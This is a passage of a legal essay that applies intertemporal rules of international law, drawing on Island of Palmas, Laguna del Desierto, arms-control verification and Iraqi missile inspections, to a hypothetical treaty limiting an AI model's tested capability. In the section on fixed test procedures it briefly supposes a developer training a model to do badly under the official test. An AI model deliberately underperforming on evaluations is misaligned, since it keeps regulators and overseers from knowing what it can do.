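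Huber then assumed, in favour of the United States, that in 1526 a state could acquire full sovereignty over land just by seeing it, but asked whether Spain still had that sovereignty in 1898. He distinguished the creation of a right from its existence, and held that a right's continued existence "shall follow the conditions required by the evolution of law". This second rule can be called the maintenance rule. By the nineteenth century, international law required a state to occupy territory effectively, and discovery alone did not meet this condition.

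He gave a reason for it earlier in the award. Sovereignty allows a state to exclude all others from its territory, and in return the state must protect the rights of other states and their nationals there. A state that never exercises authority in a place cannot protect those rights. He thought it would be odd to require effective control to acquire territory but not to keep it.

Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands. He acknowledged that the recorded acts of Dutch authority were few in some periods, with gaps between them, but Spain had practically no competing evidence.

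Huber applied sixteenth-century law to the discovery. To decide whether Spain's right had survived, he applied the law in force when Spain ceded the Philippines. Neither rule required him to apply the law of 1928. A court deciding M's case in 2031 would have even less reason to apply the law of 2031, unless a party complained of something State A did that year.

The award is also weaker authority for the maintenance rule than its fame suggests. Huber also considered the alternative view that discovery had given Spain only an incomplete title, which it had to complete by occupying the island within a reasonable time. Spain had not done so, and he added that an incomplete title could not prevail over another state's continuous and peaceful exercise of authority. The United States would have lost on this reasoning too. By contrast, both parties accepted the contemporaneity rule, and later tribunals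 have applied it many times.

### Objections to the maintenance rule

Philip Jessup, an American lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, objected to the maintenance rule in *The Palmas Island Arbitration*, published in the year of the award. He thought the rule would give new law a highly disturbing retroactive effect. Every state would constantly have to check its title to every part of its territory, in case a change in the law required it to acquire the land again. Applied to private property, he added, the rule would let a government introduce a new system of land ownership and treat titles valid under the old one as worthless.

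Huber's award contains part of an answer to Jessup's objection. He did not require states to exercise authority everywhere all the time, and he accepted that they would do so less often in remote or uninhabited places. A state that governs its territory in the ordinary way is therefore unlikely to lose title under his rule. But this answer depends on the new condition being easy to meet. If the law changed to require something that most existing titles lacked, Jessup's objection would apply in full.

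In 1975, the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars and practitioners, adopted a resolution that accepted the contemporaneity rule as a general principle. Under the resolution, a rule about a single fact applies to facts that occur while the rule is in force, and a rule about a continuing situation applies to situations that exist while the rule is in force, even if they arose earlier. The resolution also left states free to agree on a different period, subject to peremptory rules.

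This handles many of the same cases as the maintenance rule without requiring anyone to decide whether a right is being created or continuing to exist. It also reduces Jessup's problem, because a new rule affects old situations only if it is a rule about situations. A new rule on how to acquire territory would not by itself affect territory a state already had. But a rule's wording may not make clear which kind it is, as Canada and the United States found in their patent dispute.

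Some defenders of the maintenance rule valued it for the same effect that worried Jessup. In the *Western Sahara* case of 1975, Mohammed Bedjaoui, representing Algeria, argued that old territorial titles should give way to the modern right of peoples to self-determination. The Court answered the historical questions under the law of the colonial period, but it also upheld self-determination for the people of the territory. Gussen (2024), in *Ratio Evolutionis*, goes further and argues that self-determination is the foundation of the intertemporal rule, not an exception to it. He sees the rule as a way to respect historical claims while requiring them to keep up with current law.

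Manuel Gruber, whom Gussen quotes, took the opposite view in 2019. He thought it dangerous to let courts declare a border void or a nation independent just because they had reassessed the intertemporal principle. On territory, he saw little alternative to the status quo.

Most of this disagreement is about how much weight stability deserves, and borders are an extreme case. Millions of people may have built their lives around a border, and reconsidering where it lies can start a war. Licences are much less durable. Governments often require factories they licensed decades ago to meet new pollution limits, and few people would call this retroactive as long as nobody punishes the owners for past emissions. Jessup's objection is therefore weaker against a rule requiring governments to review permissions for AI services than against one requiring them to review their borders.

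### From title to permission

The maintenance rule may not apply to such permissions at all. Huber was deciding who owned an island, and a government that lets a company release a model does not acquire anything comparable to territory.

Huber's reasoning could plausibly carry over to this case. He stated both rules in terms of rights and successive legal systems, without mentioning islands. The contemporaneity rule already extends well beyond territory. According to the International Law Commission's record, Ago told his colleagues in 1976 that Huber had dealt with a lawful act, but that his principle obviously applied to wrongful acts too. Huber's reason for the maintenance rule also has a parallel here. If M runs on servers in State A, only State A has the legal authority to order them switched off, and other states depend on it to use that authority.

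The Vienna Convention contains a rule close to the maintenance rule, but only for peremptory rules. When a new peremptory rule makes an existing treaty void, rights and situations that the treaty created remain valid, but the parties may maintain them only to the extent that this does not conflict with the new rule. The United Nations collection cites this provision in the commentary on Article 13 as evidence that even the most important new rules do not make earlier conduct wrongful.

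The arguments against applying the maintenance rule seem stronger at first because State A can permit a release without having a right that other states must respect. Before 2028, it could permit any release because no rule prevented it. Articles 28 and 13 are enough to explain how that freedom ended when the treaty entered into force. Spain, by contrast, claimed a right to keep everyone else out, and somebody had to decide whether that claim had survived.

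The consequences also differ. Under the maintenance rule, a state that fails to keep up with the law loses a right. Huber did not find that Spain had done anything wrong by neglecting Palmas, and Spain owed nobody compensation for it. Even if a court applied the rule to State A's permission for M, State A could simply no longer rely on that permission. That alone would not show that State A had broken the treaty by giving it, because a complaining party would still have to establish an obligation and conduct that failed to conform to it.

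An open-weight release also leaves State A with little to maintain. The analogy works better for a hosted model, where having given permission differs from continuing to give it.

The maintenance rule is therefore a poor basis for a claim against State A. Its useful part is the distinction between creating something and keeping it. A court can draw that distinction without citing Huber, by checking whether the treaty forbids an act, a continuing situation or both.

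### The base case: the treaty was already in force

In the base case, State A permitted the release two months after the treaty entered into force. Article 28 therefore does not exclude the release, and the condition in Article 13 is met.

Under the contemporaneity rule, the treaty as it stood on 1 March 2028 governs the release. Its text was the same in June 2029, so a court would not have to choose between the earlier and current law, and State A cannot defend itself by insisting on the earlier law.

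State A could correctly reply that a scaffold from 2029 is still being used to judge what it did in 2028, but Articles 28 and 13 protect a state only against rules that did not bind it when it acted. They do not exclude later evidence here, just as they would not in the case of the faulty scoring script.

Even courts that insist on the law of the time use later material to find out what that law was. In its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, the International Court of Justice had to determine the law of 1965 to 1968, when Britain separated the islands from Mauritius. It held that it could also rely on later documents, including a 1970 declaration of the UN General Assembly, if they confirmed or interpreted rules that already existed. Similarly, a complaining party would use the June 2029 result as later evidence of an earlier state of affairs.

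The declaration was useful only because it confirmed something that already existed, and it could not have created a right for 1965. The comparison shows that the complaining party would likewise have to prove that the June 2029 result confirms something that already existed. The weights view and the combination view disagree about whether it does.

State A would do better to argue about the meaning of its promise than about retroactivity. It could say that by "able" the parties meant able with methods known at the time, so the treaty never covered what M later did in the new scaffold. The complaining party might answer with evolutive interpretation, which gives a term its present meaning because the parties intended that meaning to change over time. The commentary on Article 13 accepts that such readings are sometimes legitimate and treats them as separate from the rule that the obligation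 must have been in force.

Articles 28 and 13 protect a state only when the law was absent, so they do not cover a state that knew the law but was ignorant of a fact. State A might also say that it is unfair to hold it responsible for something nobody could have known. Many people would probably agree, and this may be what most of them mean when they call the accusation retroactive. Whether ignorance of the fact excuses State A depends on whether it promised a result or only due diligence.

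### The early release

In the first variant, where M came out in November 2027, State A has a complete defence for the act of release because the treaty did not yet bind State A when it permitted the release. This defence would hold even if the weights view is correct and M could already solve 64 tasks at that time, and even if State A had known this.

A complaining party would then point out that the weights were still online after 1 January 2028, and that thousands of people may have been running them. Article 28 does not exclude this situation, because it had not ceased to exist. The party could cite the Canadian patent case, in which an old act did not protect a state from new duties about something that still existed.

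The weakness in this argument is that the invented treaty only forbids each party to permit a release. It does not require State A to remove models from circulation, track copies or prevent anyone from using them. Canada lost because the agreement in its case required patents to last 20 years and applied that requirement to existing patents. Article 28 may allow a treaty to cover a situation that began earlier, but it does not add an obligation that the treaty lacks.

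The complaining party could also ask State A to repair the damage caused by the early release. *Blečić v. Croatia* (2006), a European Court of Human Rights decision in the United Nations collection, weighs against that claim. The applicant had lost the tenancy of her flat through a court judgment given before the European Convention on Human Rights bound Croatia, and a higher court refused her relief after the convention had entered into force there. The European Court held that the convention did not oblige states to redress wrongs or damage from before that date, and that the later refusal did not bring the earlier loss within its jurisdiction. State A could likewise argue that refusing in 2029 to undo a release from 2027 does not turn the release into a breach of the treaty.

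If M is also a hosted model, its early release protects State A much less, and the outcome would depend on whether "permit the release" includes permitting continued access. That question falls under the law of continuing breaches.

The date the permission takes effect can also matter. Suppose State A cleared M on 20 December 2027 but the developer waited until 15 January 2028 to publish the weights. State A could argue that its only act, the clearance, came before the treaty. The complaining party would answer that an omission can be a breach and that State A had two weeks under the treaty to withdraw the clearance. The complaining party seems to have the better argument, since the treaty forbids permitting a release and M was released after the treaty took effect.

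State A may have had one duty even in November 2027. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification, or has already agreed to be bound, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force. For a state that has only signed, the duty ends if it makes clear that it does not intend to join. If State A had known that M was far over the limit and rushed the release out before January, the complaining party would have a serious argument under Article 18. Releasing a single model might not defeat the treaty's purpose, but an open-weight release is permanent, which makes it worse than most things a state could do in the last weeks before a ban. But if the official score was 31 and nobody suspected a higher one, it is hard to see how State A could have been trying to get around the limit.

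The defence covers only the release of November 2027. If the developer published the same weights again on a second site in April 2028 with State A's permission, the second publication would be a new act under a treaty already in force. A court could use M's earlier history as evidence, because Article 13 does not prevent it from considering older facts relevant to a later breach. On the weights view, State A would have permitted a forbidden release, even though anyone could have downloaded the weights five months earlier.

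## Is a better test new law or new evidence?

In the early-release case, the law clearly changed after State A acted. The stricter-test variant is harder because it is unclear whether the law changed. The treaty was in force when State A permitted Model M's release, and the limit is still 50. But M's result of 64 comes from a test procedure that the parties adopted ten months after the release.

If the new procedure is new law, State A has much the same defence as in the early release. If it only measures better what the treaty already prohibited, State A does not have that defence, because intertemporal rules such as Huber's deal with changes in law and do not exclude later evidence of an earlier fact. The score of 64 could therefore be either irrelevant to the release or the main evidence that the release breached the treaty.

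No court appears to have decided whether a revised AI test is new law or new evidence. The closest case seems to be an arbitration over a valley in Patagonia, in which the judges had to decide whether modern geographical knowledge could show where a much older border ran.

### A border across unexplored land

Argentina and Chile agreed in 1881 that their frontier would follow the highest crests of the Andes that divide the waters. Explorers then found that in Patagonia the mountain range and the line dividing the waters are often far apart. Argentina wanted the frontier to follow the highest summits. According to *El fallo arbitral de Laguna del Desierto*, a note by Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Chile wanted it to follow the continental water-parting, the line between rivers that flow to the Pacific and rivers that flow to the Atlantic. The two states asked the British government to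 arbitrate, and King Edward VII issued a compromise award in 1902.

In one sector, the British arbitrators ordered the frontier to leave the southern shore of Lake San Martín and "ascend the local water-parting to Mount Fitzroy". Much of the ground in between was unexplored, and on the official map the arbitrators drew this part of the frontier as a broken line, which map-makers normally use for a feature they know exists but have not located accurately.

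Nobody discovered where the continental water-parting ran in this area until the 1940s. The maps of 1902 had put it in the wrong place, and part of the broken line crossed a river basin that drains to the Atlantic. The basin contains a lake, Laguna del Desierto. According to Chile's lawyers, nobody in 1902 had suspected that the lake existed.

In 1991 Argentina and Chile asked five judges to determine the frontier by interpreting and applying the 1902 award. Their decision, usually named after the lake, appears in the United Nations' *Boundary dispute between Argentina and Chile concerning the frontier line* (1994). The judges' geographical expert identified the water-parting between the two ends of the sector. His line largely matched Argentina's claim and left the lake on the Argentine side.

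Chile objected that applying the 1902 award in the light of later geographical knowledge would amount to revising it by assessing new facts retroactively. One of its lawyers accused Argentina of an "unacceptable manipulation of time". Argentina had argued that Chile never claimed any of the Atlantic basin in 1902, but the basin was then believed to be much smaller than it is now known to be. The headnote to *Dispute Concerning the Course of the Frontier* (1994) in International Law Reports lists the effect of this changed knowledge among the issues in the case.

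### The tribunal's answer

The tribunal rejected Chile's objection by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that the 1902 award had defined the frontier by a natural feature, whose position depends on the shape of the ground, regardless of how well anyone knows it. "The land remains unchanged", they wrote, so the water-parting of 1902 is the same one a surveyor can trace today. They called their decision declaratory, meaning that it stated where the frontier had always been and did not create a new one.

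The tribunal held, however, that neither later usage nor changes in the language could alter what "water-parting" had meant in the 1902 award. To find that meaning, it read what both states had told the British arbitrators and consulted an 1886 German monograph on watersheds. It thus applied an old definition to facts that people learned later, which is what a complaining party would ask a court to do with M.

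Chile's own earlier arguments badly weakened its case. An arbitrator may not give a party more than it asked for, so the tribunal had to decide whether Chile had claimed a line on a map in 1902 or the real water-parting, wherever it lay. Chile had repeatedly told the British arbitrators that its line did not depend on the accuracy of the maps. It had also argued that two states can sensibly adopt such a principle for unexplored regions, since both know and accept the risk. The majority considered their reading faithful to the knowledge of 1902 because Chile had known then that parts of the map might be wrong.

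Chile then asked the tribunal to revise the award or, failing that, to interpret it. The tribunal dismissed both requests on 13 October 1995, according to an article by García Jiménez, so the 1994 line stood.

### Galindo Pohl's dissent

The judges voted three to two. Each state had appointed one judge, who voted for the outcome that state wanted, and the three judges the states had chosen together split two to one. Santiago Benadava, Chile's appointee, and Reynaldo Galindo Pohl, one of the jointly chosen judges, each wrote a dissent.

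Galindo Pohl thought that contemporaneity applied to knowledge as well as to the meaning of words. In his view, a court could not attribute to the British arbitrators geographical knowledge nobody had in 1902, and it had to disregard later surveys, however accurate, when interpreting their decision. He added that the two states had asked for a decision despite the blank areas on the map and had implicitly accepted the consequences, though the majority had used the same acceptance of risk to reach the opposite result.

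His main practical objection concerned the word "local". He distinguished a local water-parting, which separates waters flowing to the same ocean, from the continental one. Much of the majority's line runs along the continental water-parting. The British arbitrators could not have expected the continental water-parting to be there, because every map they had placed it elsewhere. In his view, when they wrote "local" they meant the only kind of water-parting they knew to exist in that area. He thought a later court should have looked for it along the general course of the broken line.

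Even so, Galindo Pohl accepted some use of modern geography. He wrote that the arbitrators had lacked adequate maps and that the 1994 tribunal had to supply the missing accuracy. He disagreed with the majority about how far the tribunal could rely on later knowledge. He would have used it to locate the feature the arbitrators had in mind, but not to decide which feature that was.

State A's lawyers could use this dissent to argue that "able" covers only the kinds of elicitation the parties had in mind in 2028, such as better prompts, repeated attempts and ordinary tools, while accepting that later tests may correct M's score. If the 2029 scaffold works in a way nobody had imagined, they would compare it to the stretch of continental water-parting that nobody expected to find in that valley. The complaining party could answer that the parties knew in 2028 that elicitation would improve and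 still wrote "able". The majority treated Chile's claims about unexplored land similarly.

### Surveyors and canal builders

M's weights are the counterpart of the land. They have not changed since March 2028, so a court that followed the majority might say that the 2029 result only shows that M was over the limit all along. The analogy works well for the faulty scoring script and for a simple rewording of the prompt.

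The comparison with a survey works less well for the scaffold, because a surveyor does not affect which way a river flows. Suppose an engineer had dug a canal in 1990 that sent the lake's water to the Pacific. A survey in 1994 would have found a different water-parting, but that would not have been evidence of where the frontier lay in 1902. A scaffold is partly like the survey, because it finds answers the model already tends to produce, and partly like the canal, because it adds memory, tools and checks that the model lacked. An ability that depends on a later invention may not have existed in 2028, whereas the Patagonian water-parting existed in 1902 whether or not anyone looked for it.

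*Laguna del Desierto* therefore cannot settle the disagreement between the weights view and the combination view, because on both views a water-parting exists before anyone surveys it.

The majority also relied on a principle of topography, that between two points on the same land surface there is always exactly one water-parting. Once they knew what the word meant and where the line began and ended, only one result was possible. A model doesn't have a single score in this way. M solves 31 tasks with one method and 64 with another, and it might solve 75 with a method from 2032. An ability limit that mentions no method or level of effort is more like a frontier drawn at the highest flood mark on record, because later methods can raise a model's highest recorded score but never lower it.

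The comparison also assumes that the weights stay the same. Goemans and colleagues describe continual learning, in which a model's weights change as it gathers experience. They note that most current models do not work this way, partly because learning new tasks tends to make a model worse at old ones. If M were a hosted model that kept learning, its score in June 2029 would be evidence about the model as it was then. A complaining party would need a saved copy of the March 2028 weights to test the earlier model.

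The tribunal also had a narrower task than a court would have in M's case. For decades, Chile had granted land to settlers in parts of the disputed area. The judges found that these grants did not move the border, but nobody had asked them whether Chile had wronged Argentina by making them. Similarly, a finding that M was over the limit on 1 March 2028 would not show that State A had broken a duty.

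### Terms meant to develop

The complaining party might instead rely on evolutive interpretation and argue that the meaning of "able" has itself moved on.

The leading case is *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2009. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a permanent right to navigate part of it for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" meant trade in goods in 1858, so the right did not extend to carrying tourists. The Court disagreed. It reasoned that parties who use a generic term must know its meaning is likely to change. If their treaty is meant to last for a very long time or indefinitely, a court should generally presume that they intended the meaning to change over time. The right therefore covered the commercial transport of passengers, including tourists.

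In *Laguna del Desierto*, knowledge of the ground improved while the meaning of "water-parting" stayed the same. In the river case, the meaning of "commerce" had changed, so no discovery about the river in 1858 was needed.

One can reasonably argue that "able to solve" is a term meant to develop. "Able" is generic, and if the treaty has no end date, it also meets the Court's other condition. Anyone negotiating an AI treaty in 2027 would know that people keep finding better ways to run old models. If "able" always referred to the methods of 2028, a party could in 2035 permit the release of a new model that everybody knew how to push past the limit. The treaty would then stop protecting anyone, even though no party had broken it.

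On the other hand, the rest of the limit is very specific. The parties agreed on a list of 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, and states usually choose numbers to know in advance what is allowed. Galindo Pohl made a similar point about borders. He accepted that courts had read some terms evolutively in developing areas such as the law of the sea, but he thought the method had no place where the parties wanted stability. A capability treaty seems closer to the law of the sea than to a border, since its subject changes quickly and its parties would expect it to. I would be less confident in reading the number 50 evolutively than the word "able", because nothing suggests that the number's meaning has changed.

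Even a successful evolutive argument would probably not show that M's release was a breach. The Court was deciding what Costa Rica's boats may do under the treaty today, and Nicaragua could find out the present meaning of "commerce" before turning a boat away. If "able" had come to include elaborate scaffolds by June 2029, State A would have to apply that meaning to the next model it cleared, but M's release in March 2028 would still be judged by what the word meant then. To show a breach on that day, the complaining party has to argue that "able" was broad from the start, which relies on an old meaning and new facts, as in *Laguna del Desierto*.

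### Fixed and moving references

The 1902 award contains an example of a fixed reference, a named point that stayed on the frontier even though the parties had chosen it because of a mistake. In 1898, both states' experts put Mount Fitzroy on the frontier because they believed it stood on the continental water-parting. Surveys during the British arbitration showed that it stood east of it. Both states still agreed that the mountain remained a point on the frontier, and the 1994 tribunal treated it as one.

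A treaty can fix a test procedure in the same way, by tying the limit to the procedure in an annex of a stated date. It can also tie the limit to the best technique available, but then it must specify when the technique has to be available. The table applies three such wordings to the base case and the missed-technique case. It assumes that in the base case no technique available in March 2028 could get M to 50.

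| What "able" refers to | Scaffold invented in 2029 | Technique public in January 2028 but not used |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure annexed on 1 January 2028 | Under the limit | Under the limit, unless the procedure required the technique |
| The best technique available on the day of release | Under the limit | Over the limit |
| The best technique available at any time | Over the limit | Over the limit |

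The annexed procedure lets State A know on the day of release whether it is complying. But the limit gradually stops reflecting what models can do in practice. A developer could also train a model to do badly under that procedure, and the model would be lawful however well it did under others.

The last wording follows the danger much more closely, but under it no state could ever be sure that a release was lawful. State A could not object that this wording is retroactive. If the parties agreed in 2028 that techniques invented later would count, applying that agreement in 2029 means applying the law of 2028. They would have accepted an unknown risk in advance, much as Chile said states do when they draw a border through unexplored land. A court might still hesitate to read such an open-ended promise into a treaty that just says "able", because few governments would knowingly make it.

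Goemans and colleagues recommend an "evolutive elicitation standard", under which testing methods keep up with what realistic attackers could do. The proposal concerns testing and, despite its name, is not a rule of interpretation. They call a model's absolute capability ceiling an increasingly elusive target, and they accept that even an adaptive standard may not let a developer anticipate everything that others will get out of a model. A treaty could adopt such a standard for new releases without applying it to earlier ones, because updating the test does not by itself reopen every decision made under the old one.

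### Working through the stricter test

A court can classify the January 2029 procedure by asking whether the old definition, correctly applied to the same weights, would have put M over the limit. If so, the procedure provides new evidence that M was already over the limit when it was released. If M is over the limit only because the procedure counts something the old definition left out, the procedure is new law for the purposes of the release.

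To apply this test, the court would start with the 2028 text and set aside the new procedure. It would then list everything that changed in 2029 and add the changes back one at a time, starting with those the old definition already allowed. Suppose M's score rises from 31 to 36 when the testers correct scoring errors, to 46 when they allow twenty attempts at each task, to 53 when they add tools that were public in 2028, and to 64 when they use the new scaffold.

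If the 2028 text defined "able" as what a competent tester could get from the model with public methods, the first three changes only apply that definition properly. With those changes M reaches 53, so it was over the limit of 50 on the day of release, and the new procedure is evidence of that. The court only has to know whether M passed 50 by permitted means, so it does not need to consider the 11 further tasks that raise the score to 64 or decide how much of that score is due to the weights and how much to the scaffold.

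If the third change had brought M only to 48, the same definition would have given the opposite answer. M would then exceed the limit only with the new scaffold, which was not a public method in March 2028. A rule that counts the scaffold is a new rule when applied to that release.

Now suppose the 2028 text defined "able" as solving a task in one attempt, without tools, under the annexed procedure. Corrections to scoring errors still count, because those are errors under any definition, but gains from the extra attempts, the tools and the scaffold do not. M's correct score under the old definition is 36, so State A permitted nothing the treaty forbade. This holds even if everybody now agrees that the old procedure was poor, because the parties chose it.

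The invented treaty has neither definition. It says only "able to solve", so the test does not settle the choice between the weights view and the combination view. If a court took the combination view, State A would win on the release, but not because of non-retroactivity. The law would not have changed, and no one would have discovered a fact that was already true on the day of release.

A court would look for evidence of what the parties meant. In *Laguna del Desierto*, the judges relied on Chile's repeated statements that the real water-parting took priority over the maps. If State A's negotiators had said that the official test was only a way of finding out what a model could do, a court could hold State A to a limit on what the model can actually do. If they had insisted that a state must be able to know whether a release is lawful at the time it clears the model, that would support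 the narrower reading.

Keeping the limit at 50 in 2029 might also suggest that the parties changed only the measurement, but this depends on why they chose 50. Suppose they chose it because models that scored 50 under the old procedure had seemed dangerous in trials. If the new procedure raises most models' scores by about 30, a score of 80 now indicates roughly what 50 did before, and leaving the limit at 50 makes the prohibition much stricter. If they instead chose 50 because they considered a model that solves half the tasks by any means too dangerous to release, the number means the same under both procedures.

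The parties could also say whether they were interpreting the existing limit or changing it. The tribunal in *Laguna del Desierto* quoted a 1966 award which accepted that the later actions of the parties to a treaty can help show their common intention. If every party adopted a decision in 2029 that "able" had always included the use of scaffolds, that would be strong evidence against State A. A decision that exempted models already released would suggest new law, although states sometimes grant exemptions just to avoid a quarrel. A decision adopted by a majority over State A's objection would be much weaker evidence of what State A had promised in 2028.

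Re-running the old test could also give a misleading score. By June 2029 the 100 tasks may have leaked, and a scaffold whose builders had seen them could contain hints or answers. The score would then partly measure the leak, even though M's weights were the same as in March 2028. The testers would need a scaffold built without access to the tasks, or new tasks of the same difficulty. New tasks would give State A another argument, because the treaty's limit refers to the 100 tasks the parties agreed on.

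## Have later measurements been held against earlier acts before?

*Laguna del Desierto* was about where a line ran on the ground, but the limit in Model M's case is a number. Governments and sports bodies have also had disputes about numbers, over nuclear explosions, missiles and athletes' urine samples. In these disputes, someone produced a better measurement after the act, and someone else had to decide what it proved.

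These examples show what people have accepted as evidence about the past, and on what conditions. Their outcomes would not bind a court in M's case, because no tribunal ever ruled on the nuclear tests, UN inspectors decided about the missile, and the doping cases arose under private rules.

### Soviet explosions and the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibits underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests everywhere except underground, according to von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (1987). The remaining tests took place out of sight, so each side had to estimate the other's yields from a distance.

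The main evidence was seismic. An underground explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake, and analysts convert the magnitude they record into a yield with a formula of this form:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that analysts work out from explosions whose yields they know. American analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada. But the rock deep under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion of the same yield produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan.

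As an example with invented figures, suppose a is 4.0 and b is 0.8 in Nevada, and the Soviet site adds 0.3 to the magnitude. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons then has a magnitude of about 6.04. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula unchanged will estimate 356 kilotons, and one who first subtracts 0.2 instead of 0.3 will estimate 200 kilotons. Both will report a violation, although the test did not exceed the limit.

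In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), an advocacy paper, treated the violations as established. Analysts later adopted a larger correction for geology when converting the same recordings into kilotons, which lowered their estimates of Soviet yields and weakened the accusation.

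In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams each measured an explosion at the other's test site with instruments close to the blast. This method is called hydrodynamic measurement because rock close to an explosion behaves like a fluid. The speed of the shock wave through the rock indicates the yield. Seismologists could then compare their estimates from distant stations with a yield measured near the blast. According to the Arms Control Association, hydrodynamic measurement became one of the treaty's verification methods, along with seismic monitoring and on-site inspection.

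Better instruments could not settle how much doubt was acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) discusses a related argument over a complete test ban. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to avoid being caught. Both made technical claims, but the science did not determine either side's standard of proof. In a dispute about M, the complaining party would probably assume a very skilled user, and State A would assume an ordinary one.

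#### A limit that was not yet in force

Under the rule in Article 28, a Soviet test in 1982 would not have breached the treaty itself even if its yield had been proven to be 300 kilotons, because the treaty entered into force only on 11 December 1990. Neither state ratified it for many years, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, but in 1976 each announced separately that it would observe the limit in the meantime.

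An accuser would have had to rely on a signatory's duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty, or on the 1976 announcement. Such an announcement can bind a state if the state intends it to, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 in a case about French nuclear tests. In the early-release variant, State A has the same defence the Soviet Union would have had, and it has made no announcement that an accuser could rely on instead.

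#### Slight, unintended breaches

The two governments had dealt in advance with a different problem. The Soviet side pointed out in the negotiations that weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a weapon that is expected to yield 145 kilotons but turns out to be more powerful.

After talks in 1974 and 1976, the two sides recorded an understanding, which FAS reproduces. Both would make every effort to comply, but they accepted that uncertain predictions might lead to "slight, unintended breaches of the 150 kiloton threshold". One or two such breaches a year would not count as violations, though the other side could look into them.

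This understanding covers what the testing state could not predict, but not the other state's mistakes in measuring the result. State A could compare itself to the weapon designers, since it also relied on an honest estimate that turned out to be too low. But M's score of 64 is 28 percent over the limit, and it would be hard to call the same excess slight in a nuclear test, where it would mean a yield of 192 kilotons against a limit of 150.

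There is also less reason to tolerate small excesses in models than in explosions. A test over the limit is finished almost at once, so allowing one or two a year does not create a growing stock. Published models stay in circulation, so the number over the limit would grow with each one allowed.

### A missile that flew 183 kilometres

After the Gulf War of 1991, Security Council resolution 687 prohibited Iraq from possessing ballistic missiles with a range greater than 150 kilometres. Shorter-range missiles remained lawful, so Iraq could keep its engineers and factories and work close to the limit. UNMOVIC, which replaced an earlier UN commission in 1999 as the body responsible for inspections in Iraq, describes what followed in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006).

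The inspectors knew that a range figure was not enough for a missile still under development. Range depends on a missile's payload, fuel load and engine burn time, and engineers can change all three after a test flight. The inspectors therefore added limits that were easier to check. In 1994 they told Iraq to keep the diameter of its liquid-fuelled design below 600 millimetres. In 1997 they forbade the use of parts from the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile, in missiles meant for ground targets. Iraq never formally accepted these limits but respected them until the inspectors left in December 1998.

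While the inspectors were gone, Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2, which had a diameter of 760 millimetres and an SA-2 engine. The inspectors returned in November 2002, and Iraq itself declared that some test flights had exceeded the limit. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003) that the longest had reached 183 kilometres. *UN Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles* (Hanely, 2003) reports that he told diplomats in private that 13 of 40 flights had exceeded 150 kilometres.

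Thirteen flights went over the limit, but Iraq said that the missile was unfinished and that the final version would stay below 150 kilometres. It also argued that flights would be shorter once the missiles carried their full warheads and guidance systems. Aaron Karp, an expert on missile proliferation whom Hanely quotes, thought the Iraqis had a point and expected a heavy version and a light one.

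The objection was reasonable physics. A lighter missile is travelling faster when its engine stops, and a little more speed makes a large difference to range. For a projectile on flat ground with no air, the greatest possible range is

R = v²/g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. By this formula, a range of 150 kilometres requires a speed of 1,213 metres per second, and 183 kilometres requires 1,340. An increase of about 10 percent in speed adds 22 percent to the range. A real missile flies through air and is already high up when its engine stops, so the figures are only illustrative.

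#### The panel and the order to destroy

UNMOVIC put the question to outside experts on 10 and 11 February 2003, nominated by the governments of China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Blix's letter to the Iraqi government, published as *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter* (2003), these experts had the results of four computer simulations that experts from four different countries had run on data Iraq had declared.

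The panel concluded unanimously that both variants of the missile Iraq had declared could fly more than 150 kilometres. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix said that Iraq was therefore not allowed to have them. A week later he ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March, along with their warheads, the engines meant for them, the production equipment and the design software.

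Reuters reported that Iraq agreed in principle but called the decision unjustified. By the time the inspectors withdrew in March, days before the American-led invasion, they had supervised the destruction of 72 of the 97 missiles Iraq had declared.

A test flight beyond the limit was not always enough for a ruling. Another Iraqi missile, the Al Fatah, had reached 161 kilometres in a test, but the panel wanted clearer data before assessing it, and UNMOVIC left Iraq without deciding. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the invasion, concluded in September 2004 that the Al Fatah also exceeded the limit.

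#### How the conditions decided the answer

The wording of the rules gave little support to Iraq's argument about weight. Resolution 687 covered missiles with a range greater than 150 kilometres but did not say what payload that range assumed. The monitoring plan that the Security Council approved later in 1991 prohibited any delivery system "capable of a range greater than 150 kilometres regardless of payload", in the words of UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), so Iraq could not defend a missile by promising to load it heavily.

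An equivalent limit for M would apply regardless of prompt, number of attempts or sampling method. Under such a limit, State A could not rely on the official testers' decision to allow M only one attempt, just as Iraq could not rely on the weight of its warheads.

The 2029 scaffold is harder to fit into this comparison. Iraq could also have extended the Al Samoud 2's range by modifying it. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) mentions a larger engine, longer fuel tanks, two engines side by side and an additional booster stage. The inspectors looked for such projects and found no direct evidence of any. The panel's conclusion had not depended on these modifications, because the missile could exceed the limit as built.

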